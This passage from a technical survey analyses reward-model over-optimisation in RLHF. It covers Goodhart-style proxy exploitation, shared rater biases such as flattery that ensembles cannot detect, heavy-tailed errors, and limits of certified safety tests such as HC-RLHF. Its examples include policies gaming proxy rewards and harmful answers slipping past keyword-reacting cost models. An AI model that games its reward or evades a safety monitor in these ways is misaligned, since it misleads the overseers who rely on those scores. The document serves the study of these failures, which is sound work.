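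There are good reasons to discount the worst case. A neural network doesn't assign scores to answers independently. Bomb instructions with emojis have a lot in common with ordinary bomb instructions, and a reward model that penalises one will probably penalise the other to some extent. The theorems also allow reward models to give scores far outside the true range, which a developer can prevent. If the developer in the last example had limited scores to between 0 and 1, training could have multiplied the probability of any answer by at most e^(1/τ), or about 22,000. The harmful answer would have stayed below 1 in 45,000. (This works for one very rare answer. If all harmful answers together had a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the reference model, the limit would guarantee nothing.)

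Fluri suggests that the theorems may help explain why jailbreaks are so hard to remove. The connection is plausible but loose, because in the theorems optimisation leads the policy to a rare bad answer, while in a jailbreak a user supplies an unusual prompt. Thin data coverage may contribute to both, but the existence of jailbreaks doesn't show that training produces the reward models the theorems describe.

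However, optimisation tends to favour answers that the reward model overrates, and the three-answer example shows how likely such answers are. With ten rare bad answers, a serious mistake was almost certain, even without an adversary. The example treats answers as unrelated, which is too pessimistic for neural networks, while assuming known features is too optimistic. Real reward models lie somewhere between the two, and none of these theorems shows where.

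The worst-case theorems show that a low average test error alone does not rule out a very bad policy, though they are less convincing about how often training fails. A developer who argues that a model is safe because its reward model is accurate on held-out comparisons must therefore also assume something about how that reward model generalises. Zhu and colleagues make one such assumption, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which ties the score of a rare answer to the scores of common ones. If that assumption fails, the confidence bounds may not contain the true reward, and pessimism loses its guarantee.

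These conditions are hard to check before release. Fluri and colleagues derive an exact test for whether a distribution is safe when there is no penalty, but computing it requires the true reward. The coverage factor in Zhu and colleagues' bound depends on the best policy's answers, which the developer doesn't know either. A developer can, however, calculate the width of the confidence intervals for the answers the trained policy gives. Wide intervals would be a useful warning, though narrow ones would prove little if the features were wrong.

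The tolerance formula suggests that new labels would be most useful for rare pairs. The tolerance is proportional to the probability of the rarest pair, so adding ordinary comparisons doesn't increase it, because they leave that probability unchanged. Suppose a developer deliberately writes harmful answers in one neglected style and raises their share of the data from one in a billion to one in 10,000. A mistake about that style then adds 100,000 times as much to the average error. An ordinary test is therefore far more likely to reveal the mistake, though this method works only for styles that somebody has thought of.

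## Experiments that optimise against a reward with a known answer

The worst-case theorems don't show how often training goes wrong. Experiments could help, but nobody observes u, so an experimenter can't see when true value starts to fall. Asking people at every stage of training would take an enormous number of labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided the problem by using a large reward model in place of people. Its models are small by today's standards, but later experiments still follow its design.

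### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, treated the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, as the truth. A policy wrote pairs of answers to prompts, and the answer with the higher gold score in each pair counted as preferred. The researchers generated 100,000 of these comparisons, set a tenth aside for testing, and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against one proxy at a time and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score throughout.

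They applied optimisation pressure in two ways. One was best-of-n selection by proxy score. Its divergence from the starting policy follows from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The calculated divergence is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. The other method was reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself, and its divergence was measured during training.

In both cases the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. This decline, called over-optimisation, is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

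### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues define d as the square root of the KL divergence. They set the gold score of the starting policy to 0 and fit one curve to each method, with constants α and β that depend on the proxy and its data. Setting a curve's derivative to zero gives its peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
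| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | α/β | e^(α/β) |

(A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score for best-of-n. By the paper's own formula that is where the maximum occurs.)

Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers the score falls to 1.16, and it would take some 200 billion to lose the whole gain. The decline is this slow because each further unit of divergence requires almost three times as many answers. Reinforcement learning has no such constraint, and without a penalty its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

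The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and the curve then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is less reliable near the start, where its slope is infinite, which the researchers don't believe is correct.

The decline itself needs an explanation, because ordinary noise in the proxy would not produce one. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both have normal distributions centred on zero, the expected gold score of an answer with proxy score s is

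s · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the true score and the proxy's error have equal variances, half of any high proxy score is real on average. Optimising the proxy further then raises the true score by less than the proxy score suggests, but never lowers it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline in the true score mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, where the two scores are less closely related. This is the same coverage problem, and it can be observed directly here because the true score is known.

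If coverage is the cause, fresh labels should help. Gao and colleagues work out what their curve implies if a developer retrains the proxy k times during optimisation, each time on the current policy's answers. Assuming that α and β stay the same and that distances add up, the gold score at distance d would rise by β · d · log k, and the peak score would be k times as high. This can't continue for large k, and they expect the formula to fail once the steps between retrainings become very short.

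### More labels and larger reward models

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. At 2,000, their test loss was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the loss only to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different ones lowered it to 0.655. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data always gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Larger proxies had the same effect, and the constants changed smoothly with proxy size, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed and β fell as proxies grew, so a larger proxy mainly delayed the decline in gold score.

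Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one and test it at larger scale. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a fraction p of all answers relevant. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can raise the average true reward by more than

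σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The data term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the developer knows nothing about answers outside the comparisons. Even with perfect knowledge of the 2pM suitable answers, the policy could only pick the best of them, and the best of that many normal draws, when there are many, exceeds the average by only about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

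The formula also gives the divergence beyond which further optimisation can't add anything. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, this limit is 13.3. If only one answer in a thousand suits a given prompt, it is 6.4. In either case, ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only 2.3.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. A curve in log M did nearly as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better than √(log M) once the researchers added noise that flipped a third of the labels. The data therefore show that returns diminish very fast, but don't establish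 the exact form of the curve. Achieving the same improvement again as between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons under the √(log M) curve, or 150 million under the log M curve.

Every prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered a thousand. The curve may therefore reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of labels.

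In their proofs, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy equal to the average true reward given all the comparisons, computed with the correct prior. However hard one optimises, a policy's average score under this proxy always equals its average true reward, and gains level off without reversing. Perfect inference could therefore prevent over-optimisation in principle. But the result requires a correct prior over every possible answer and labels that come from the true reward, and no developer has either.

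### Higher test accuracy and worse policies

Fluri and colleagues proved that a reward model can pass its test and still produce a bad policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a milder version of this in practice. Their judges were language models that read two stories and named the better one, trained to imitate a gold judge with 32 billion parameters. At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, judges that wrote out their reasoning before answering agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories than judges that answered at once.

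The researchers then used the judges to train policies, sampling new pairs of stories from the current policy as training went on. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating. The average gap was 126 points on the Elo scale (a chess rating system that uses the Bradley–Terry formula), so the better policy's story would win about 67% of the time. Policies trained by the reasoning judges also fell further after their peaks, losing an average of 130 points, compared with 60 for policies trained by the other judges.

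Part of the study compared checkpoints from the training of a single reasoning judge. The judge agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of the test pairs after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier checkpoint trained the better policy. A developer who chose between the two by test accuracy would have picked the worse one for training a policy, even with a very tight confidence interval.

Raychev and colleagues don't claim that reasoning caused the reversal, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. Their intervals exclude zero in five of the eight comparisons, but don't account for variation between training runs. The result still undermines the practice of ranking reward models by accuracy on a fixed test set.

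Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger one did not seem to exploit the proxy sooner. Under a reasoning judge in the 2026 study, however, the policy with 4 billion parameters peaked around step 320 and the one with 8 billion around step 130. The results may be compatible, since steps and divergence are different measures, but neither gives much reason to assume that a more capable policy is as safe to optimise as a weaker one.

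### What a gold model leaves out

In all these experiments the gold model is right by definition. The proxies still contain some specification error, because a network with 12 million parameters could not reproduce one with 6 billion even with unlimited data, and because the comparisons don't cover the answers that optimisation finds. But the experiments leave out systematic error in the labels. Gold labels may be noisy, but their average always favours the answer that the experiment counts as better. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work.

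In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Of 30,000 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sentence about potholes letting water in, which had a gold score of 0.55. Further optimisation therefore counted as an improvement in this experiment, even though it replaced the correct answer with a wrong one.

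The stories in Raychev and colleagues' study support the same conclusion. When the judge and the policy had 4 billion parameters each and the judge answered immediately, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak rating began with the same line. The gold judge compares two stories at a time and learned from Reddit votes on human-written stories, so it was not trained to penalise an opening that thousands of other stories share. A different language model also compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy. It preferred the policy with the higher gold ratings 42 times, close to the 40 expected by chance.

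A gold curve therefore shows where a policy starts to get worse by the labeller's standard, but its true value may have begun to fall much earlier. If the gold model gave higher scores to flattery, as the raters in the chatbot example do, the gold score would rise while the policy's answers became worse for users from the first step.

To find the real peak, a developer would have to audit the policy at several stages of training. Suppose the policy's answers are truly better than the starting model's 55% of the time at one stage and 52% at a later one. Detecting that drop at two standard errors takes about 2,200 audited comparisons at each stage. An audit of that size is feasible for everyday quality, but far too small for harms that occur once in a million answers.

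### Ensembles and the errors their members share

If a proxy overrates some strange answers by accident, a second proxy should overrate different ones. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in a small version of the gold-model design. They trained five proxies on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the data. They then combined the five scores in three ways, the simplest of which was to take the mean. The other two were pessimistic, using either the lowest score or the mean minus a multiple of the variance between the scores.

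Each experiment was run twice, once with clean labels and once with 25% of the labels flipped at random, which is close to the rate at which human raters disagree. With best-of-n, ensembles raised the final gold score over that of the average single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The two pessimistic rules showed no over-optimisation with up to 12,500 answers. Using the mean led to over-optimisation when labels were noisy, because a single proxy with a far too high score can raise the mean. Four or five ensemble members were enough, and the size of the variance penalty mattered little.

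It makes sense that ensembles helped more with noisy labels. Random flips still leave the better answer ahead in three comparisons out of four, so they do harm through estimation error. But an ensemble can detect only part of this error, because all five members were trained on the same flipped labels. If a rare bad answer wins its only comparison by luck, all five may well score it highly. Coste and colleagues could have given each member different data, but smaller datasets made the individual proxies worse.

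An error that comes from the raters is harder still to see. Write member i's score as

r̂_i = u + b + e_i

where b is a bias common to all members and e_i is the member's own error. The variance between members depends only on the e_i. The shared bias b cancels out of it completely, and it raises the lowest score by exactly as much as the mean. A hypothetical example with a variance penalty of one half shows the effect.

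| Answer | True value | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.50 |
| Garbled | 0.0 | −0.1, 0.0, 0.0, 0.1, 9.0 | 1.8 | −0.1 | −4.68 |

The mean rule picks the garbled answer. Both pessimistic rules pick the flattering one, for which the members' scores vary least. Pessimism even leaves the plain answer slightly further behind the flattering one, because the members' scores for the plain answer vary more.

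Reward models that do equally well on ordinary test data can score optimised answers very differently, so a policy trained against one may gain nothing by the standard of another that learned from the same comparisons. An ensemble exploits this disagreement, and how much its members disagree depends on how they were trained. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalise better than ensembles whose members differ only in fine-tuning, and both kinds outperform a single reward model. Even the more varied ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, because on some answers all the members make similar mistakes, which adding more members of the same kind would not correct.

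A developer could get more from an ensemble whose members have different sources of error, such as raters with different instructions or experts who had time to check the facts. Disagreement between members would then reveal biases that only some groups have, but not biases that all of them share.

### Heavy tails and the limits of the KL penalty

The experiments give mixed evidence that the KL penalty protects against an unreliable reward model. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like early stopping, since the gold score at a given divergence was the same with or without it, though they warn that this could depend on their training settings. With noisy labels, Coste and colleagues could prevent over-optimisation of a single proxy only with a penalty that markedly lowered the final gold score. When they used a pessimistic ensemble, a penalty one-twentieth as strong was enough and barely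 lowered the score. Raychev and colleagues got the highest gold ratings with the weakest of five penalties.

Whether a small KL divergence offers any protection depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. A policy could usually answer like the reference model but, with probability p, resample from it until an answer scores above a threshold t. If the reference model produces such answers with probability q, the new policy's KL divergence is at most p · log(1/q), while its average score rises by roughly p · t or more.

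Now suppose the errors have a heavy tail, so that extreme scores are rare but their probability falls slowly as the score rises. In the table, the chance of a score above t is 1/t², and p is 1/√t.

| Threshold t | Chance q under the reference model | Share p of altered answers | Rise in average score, at least | KL divergence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 10 | 0.92 |
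| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1% | 100 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.03 |

When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy's score can grow without limit while its divergence from the original model shrinks towards zero, so no divergence penalty of fixed strength can outweigh the gain. If the errors are also independent of true value, and true value is not heavy-tailed, the extreme scores come almost entirely from error, and the answers that receive them are no better than average. This failure is known as catastrophic Goodhart.

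The scheme fails when errors are normally distributed, because the chance of a score above t falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). Altering an answer to gain t in score therefore adds about t²/2 to the divergence. With a penalty of strength τ, the penalty exceeds the gain when t is above 2/τ. The answers still worth choosing also tend to be better, by the formula for normal noise above.

The proxy scores in the published curves show no sign of a heavy tail within the range tested. Gao and colleagues report that proxy scores eventually grew about in proportion to √KL, as normal tails would produce. Between n = 1,000 and n = 60,000, the highest of n normal scores rises by about a third, whereas under the 1/t² tail it would rise nearly eightfold. On the sponge riddle, the highest proxy score rose from 0.90 with 100 answers to 0.95 with 30,000.

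But 60,000 samples provide very little information about answers rarer than one in 60,000, which reinforcement learning can reach. The proxy scores also combine true value and error, so they don't isolate the tail of the error. Capping the reward, which limited the damage from a single rare answer in the previous section, also rules out the unlimited case here, but it doesn't help with moderate errors that many answers share.

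## A fine-tuning method that certifies its own safety test

The methods described so far produce a policy no matter how weak the evidence for it is. High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF) can also decline to produce one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train a model, test it on prompts kept out of training, and return it only if it passes. They prove that the whole procedure returns an unsafe model with probability at most δ, which the developer chooses. This is close to what most people would expect from a guarantee, so the theorem's definition of "unsafe" matters a good deal.

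### Algorithms that can refuse

The form of the theorem comes from Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, which is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable, and a tolerance δ. The designer of the algorithm must then ensure that

P( g(result) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

without the user having to know the distribution behind the data. Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. One of theirs adjusted insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, where g measured the increase in dangerously low blood sugar. In 200 trials it never chose a treatment that made low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often did, although its reward penalised low blood sugar. Another algorithm predicted the university grades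 of 43,303 students while keeping the average errors for men and women within 0.05 of each other, with a probability of about 95%.

In both cases g depends on something people can measure, such as a blood sugar level or a grade. No instrument measures the harm in a chatbot's answer, so a developer who wants a Seldonian chatbot must first find a way to score that harm. Thomas and colleagues also state that their framework does not cover undesirable behaviours the user never considered.

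### Separate labels for help and harm

HC-RLHF gets its harm score from an earlier method, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). *Safe RLHF* had crowdworkers compare the same two answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. When the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer is rated more helpful and a refusal is rated more harmless. The crowdworkers also labelled each answer safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and harmful otherwise. Separating helpfulness from safety made the labels more consistent. Raters agreed with one another on 69% of the helpfulness labels and 67% of the safety labels, compared with 62% when a single label covered both.

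The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, and the harm comparisons train a cost model ĉ, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. Dai and colleagues wanted ĉ to be at most 0 for every possible answer. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce this, so they limited the average cost instead. They applied the method three times to a model with 7 billion parameters. On an evaluation set, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's.

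That is a large improvement, but Safe RLHF offers no assurance that a newly trained model will meet the limit on average cost. HC-RLHF was designed to add that assurance.

### Training with a margin, then testing

The developer first divides the prompts into a training set and a safety set. Training maximises the reward, with the usual KL penalty, under the condition

mean of ĉ + K · (standard deviation of ĉ) ≤ h

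where h is the developer's limit on average cost. The term with K adds a safety margin. Training compares many versions of the model with the same limit, and some will meet it by luck, so K is larger than a single test would require. With δ = 0.1, batches of 128 answers and a safety set of 4,000 prompts, the paper's formula makes K about 0.5.

The finished candidate then answers the prompts in the safety set, and the cost model scores its answers. From these m scores, with standard deviation s, the developer calculates an upper confidence bound by Student's t-test:

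U = mean + t · s/√m

For δ = 0.1 and a large m, t is about 1.28. If U is at most h, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the old model. (The printed algorithm compares U with 0, which is correct only when h is 0.)

Suppose h is 0 and the 4,000 scores have a standard deviation of 10. The second term of U is then 0.2. A candidate with a mean score of −0.3 passes. One with a mean score of −0.1 fails, even though its true mean may well be below 0.

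The proof is short. The method returns an unsafe model only if the true mean is above h while U is at or below h. The upper bound is then below the true mean, which happens with probability at most δ. Returning no model counts as safe by definition. Unlike the theorems that require coverage, this one makes no assumption about the training data, because the test uses the finished policy's own answers. It does assume that the average of the scores is normally distributed, which is approximately true in large samples unless a few extreme scores dominate. Chittepu and colleagues also give a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only a known range for the scores. If scores run from −20 to 20, this version increases the margin in the example from 0.2 to 0.7.

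The chance that a returned model is unsafe can be much higher than δ. Suppose that nine candidates in ten are slightly unsafe and have a 10% chance of passing, while the safe ones always pass. On average, 100 runs then return nine unsafe models and ten safe ones. Almost half of the returned models are unsafe, even though the theorem holds. Repeated attempts also raise the risk. If a developer tests seven of these unsafe candidates, each on fresh prompts, the chance that at least one passes is 52%. An outsider relying on the certificate therefore needs to know how many candidates failed before one passed.

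### Thirty trials and five limits

Chittepu and colleagues tested HC-RLHF on three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. To check the theorem, they ran it 30 times on the smallest model with h = 0 and δ = 0.1, each time resampling 1,000 training examples from the same data. None of the 30 resulting models was unsafe when evaluated on a large held-out dataset.

Zero failures in 30 trials is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. A method that fails 9.5% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 30 independent trials without a failure, and one that fails 5% of the time has a 21% chance. The result therefore barely supports the claim it was meant to check.

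It also reveals little about the safety test, because all 30 candidates passed and the method would have returned the same models without it. They probably passed mainly because of the margin used in training. With a safety set of 4,000 prompts, the test requires the mean to be only 0.02 standard deviations below the limit, while training aims for about 0.5.

In a second experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with five different limits, using 72,000 training examples and reserving 4,000 for the test.

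| Limit h on average cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF meets the limit | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| HC-RLHF meets the limit | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Each entry comes from a single trial, which the authors acknowledge is too few to estimate a failure rate. Safe RLHF also aims directly at the limit, so occasional misses aren't surprising. A developer could add a margin to Safe RLHF by choosing a stricter limit, and the experiment doesn't show how much of HC-RLHF's advantage would then remain.

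The extra caution did not seem to make the models less helpful. The next table shows how often a GPT-4-class model preferred HC-RLHF's answers to those of Safe RLHF. The first comparison for each model used prompts from eight categories of harm, and the others used 100 unseen test prompts.

| Model and criterion | HC-RLHF wins | Ties | Safe RLHF wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B, overall | 28% | 55% | 17% |
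| Llama 3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, overall | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

The lead in helpfulness is clear for both models, but the lead in harmlessness is less certain because 46 wins to 29 is only about two standard errors from an even split.

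### What the certified score measures

In the theorem, a model is unsafe if the average of ĉ over its answers is above h. How much that has to do with harm depends on the cost model.

A cost score of 0 also has no clear meaning in HC-RLHF. Dai and colleagues gave it one by adding terms to the training loss that push the scores of answers labelled harmful above 0 and those of answers labelled safe below it. HC-RLHF leaves these terms out and trains the cost model only on comparisons, which can't determine where harm begins. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment with the same preference data, in which the starting model's answers had an average cost of about 0. If that was also true of HC-RLHF, a certificate with h = 0 means roughly that the new model is no more harmful, on average, than the starting model.

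Labelling each answer as safe or unsafe makes 0 the boundary between them again, but the cost model still makes mistakes. The cost models of Dai and colleagues put 85% to 96% of test answers on the correct side of 0 and ranked 70% to 76% of pairs correctly. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) explain one cause. Five answers to a prompt come with five safety labels but ten comparisons. Even if all five are safe, the comparisons require the least safe answer to score higher than the others, which can push its score above 0 and class it as unsafe.

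They also found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacted to keywords. When a prompt asked how a character in a novel could pick a lock, the cost model rated as unsafe a reply that said this can't be done without a lockpick and advised calling a locksmith. It also rated as unsafe a refusal to help someone obtain government data, apparently because the refusal contained the words "dangerous" and "unethical". Mistakes like these make a model needlessly cautious. It is worse for safety when harmful answers get through, which Pandit and colleagues warn can happen if the answers avoid the keywords.

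Training a policy to reduce ĉ encourages it to avoid whatever the cost model scores as harmful, including keywords. The safety test can't detect this, because it uses new prompts but the same cost model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the policy would have passed a held-out test that relied on the proxy, even as its gold score fell.

As in the flattery example, the remedy is an independent audit. Suppose raters check 4,000 of the policy's answers and find 2.45% harmful, the rate that Dai and colleagues reported for their final model. The upper bound on the harmful rate at δ = 0.1 is then 2.8%. This certificate looks less impressive, but it bounds harm as people judge it, zero means no harmful answers, and the statistical method is almost the same. In HC-RLHF the specification error in the cost model is almost certainly larger than the estimation error that the test controls, which is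 only a few hundredths of a standard deviation with 4,000 prompts.

### How a mean can hide a disaster

HC-RLHF keeps Safe RLHF's limit on expected cost and adds a limit on the chance of misjudging that cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (2026)* describes this as replacing the limit on expected cost with a high-confidence guarantee, which is easy to misread as a guarantee about something other than expected cost.

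Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers in the safety test. The cost model scores 999 of them at −5 and one, a disaster, at +100. The average is

(999 × (−5) + 100) / 1,000 ≈ −4.9

The upper bound U is about −4.8, so the model would pass even with h = −4. The true average could easily be that low, so this is not a statistical mistake. With h = 0, the true average would meet the limit even if 4.7% of all answers were disasters.

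Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation", because very safe answers make up for harmful ones. They started one experiment with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training against the average did not make it safer. Their method penalises only the positive part of each answer's cost, so very safe answers cannot offset harmful ones. This reduced the number of unsafe answers.

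One could instead give disasters such high scores that even rare ones raise the average above the limit, but then the t-test fails. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is a disaster that scores 100,000, and the rest score −5. The true average is about +5, which is unsafe when h = 0. A sample of 4,000 answers has a 67% chance of containing no disasters. If it contains none, every score is −5 and the model passes. The test's error rate is therefore at least 67%, though δ is 10%. A test based on Hoeffding's inequality would correctly reject the model, but because the range of possible scores is so wide, it would need about 460 million answers to pass a model that always scored −5.

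*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, which shares its first author with HC-RLHF, makes the same criticism of limits on expected cost. Its method, RAD, sorts the costs of the new and reference policies' answers into two lists and compares them position by position, and it can give more weight to the highest costs. The researchers compared the resulting models with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a benchmark of adversarial requests. One version that emphasised high costs won 28% of the comparisons and lost 20%, while the version with equal weights won 38% and lost 40%.

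RAD's constraint only requires that the gains at the positions that improve add up to a large enough total. If most answers become much safer, the constraint can still hold while the worst ones become more harmful. The paper's guarantee of lower risk therefore requires that no position get worse. The researchers report that such declines typically approach zero by the end of training, but the constraint does not ensure this.

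### How many trials a rare failure takes

A simpler way to make a certificate about disasters is to score each answer 1 if it is a disaster and 0 otherwise, so that the mean is the rate of disasters. The Seldonian framework allows this choice of g, and an audit could supply the labels.

The difficulty is the number of labels. If each independent trial has a probability p of failure, then n trials produce no failures with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, this probability must be at most 0.05, so

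n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

This is why 3,000 harmless answers were enough in an earlier example to rule out rates of harmful answers above about 0.1%. A single harmful answer would raise the number of trials required by more than half.

| Rate to rule out | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
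| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

At one minute per answer, one person would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work, to check three million answers. With HC-RLHF's safety set of 4,000 prompts, a perfect result would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,300.

A low δ can hide this limitation. Reducing δ from 10% to one in a million raises t from 1.28 to about 4.8. With 4,000 prompts, the required margin grows from 0.02 to only 0.08 standard deviations. A developer could then claim that the procedure has a one-in-a-million chance of returning an unsafe model, without having learned anything about harms that occur once in a million answers. (The normal approximation is also least reliable at such extreme confidence levels.)

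An automated judge could check three million answers much faster, but if it misses half of all disasters and flags none, the test only rules out rates above two in a million. To calculate that bound, the developer would have to know how often the judge misses a disaster, and measuring this requires many real examples. Searching for failures with difficult prompts is often a better use of effort. It can show that a failure exists, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary users will encounter it. A safety case would probably need both kinds of evidence.

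### When users change their prompts

All these calculations assume that the test prompts resemble those the model will receive after release. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes a stationary prompt distribution. They warn that harmful prompts may become more common and that "users may rephrase inputs to evade detection", and they leave such changes to future work.

The certificate can quickly stop holding when the mix of prompts changes. In the earlier example, the average cost is −4.9 if one prompt in 1,000 leads to the answer with a cost of +100. If users share that prompt and it grows to 10% of the traffic, the average rises to +5.5, which no longer meets the limit even though the model hasn't changed. For an attacker who sends only that prompt, the average cost is +100.

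A developer can handle gradual changes by repeating the test on recent prompts. Attackers are harder to handle because they look for whatever the last test missed. From the second round of Safe RLHF onwards, Dai and colleagues had researchers attack the model and added the successful prompts to the training data. A developer could also draw a safety set from such attacks, but the bound would apply only to attacks produced in the same way.

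### Controlling a policy that already exists

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, take a different approach. They begin with a policy π_safe that already meets the developer's risk limit and a newly optimised policy π_new that may not. Without further training, they combine the two into a policy that gives each answer a probability proportional to

min{ π_new(y | x), β · π_safe(y | x) }

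The cap β controls how much more likely an answer can become. Suppose the safe policy gives a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, the new one does so 20% of the time, and the limit on harmful answers is 1%. With β = 8, the harmful answer gets a weight of 0.008 and the other answers a total weight of 0.8, so the combined policy gives the harmful answer just under 1% of the time. With β = 10, it would do so 1.2% of the time. The cap applies to every answer separately, unlike a KL penalty.

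In practice the developer doesn't know these rates and must estimate them from the safe policy's past answers. The method reweights the recorded losses by how likely each answer is under the combined policy, then adds a term that assumes the next answer will be as bad as possible. It raises β step by step and stops before the estimated risk first exceeds the limit. Choosing the boldest policy that looks safe would favour policies whose risk the data happen to underestimate, and the theorem accounts for this selection. It states that

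expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε

where α is the risk limit, B is the largest possible loss, and ε measures how much the choice of β depends on any single example.

HC-RLHF limits how often it returns a model whose average cost is too high, but not how high that cost can be. Conformal policy control instead limits the expected loss across repeated calibrations. With α = 1% and a negligible ε, one calibration in five could produce a policy that is harmful 5% of the time, if the others produced policies that are never harmful. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is less informative about individual decisions and depends on the distribution of prompts remaining stable. The theorem also requires exact weights, which take too much computation to calculate, so the experiments approximate them.

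The language-model test of policy control used a network with 14 million parameters to propose sequences for a simplified version of protein design. Without control, the share of proposals that violated the design rules rose above 80%. The method kept violations under control, and limits above 60% even produced slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A program could check every sequence against the rules, so the experiment avoided the specification error that affects a learned cost model. Applying the method to a chatbot would still require a trustworthy way to label harmful answers.

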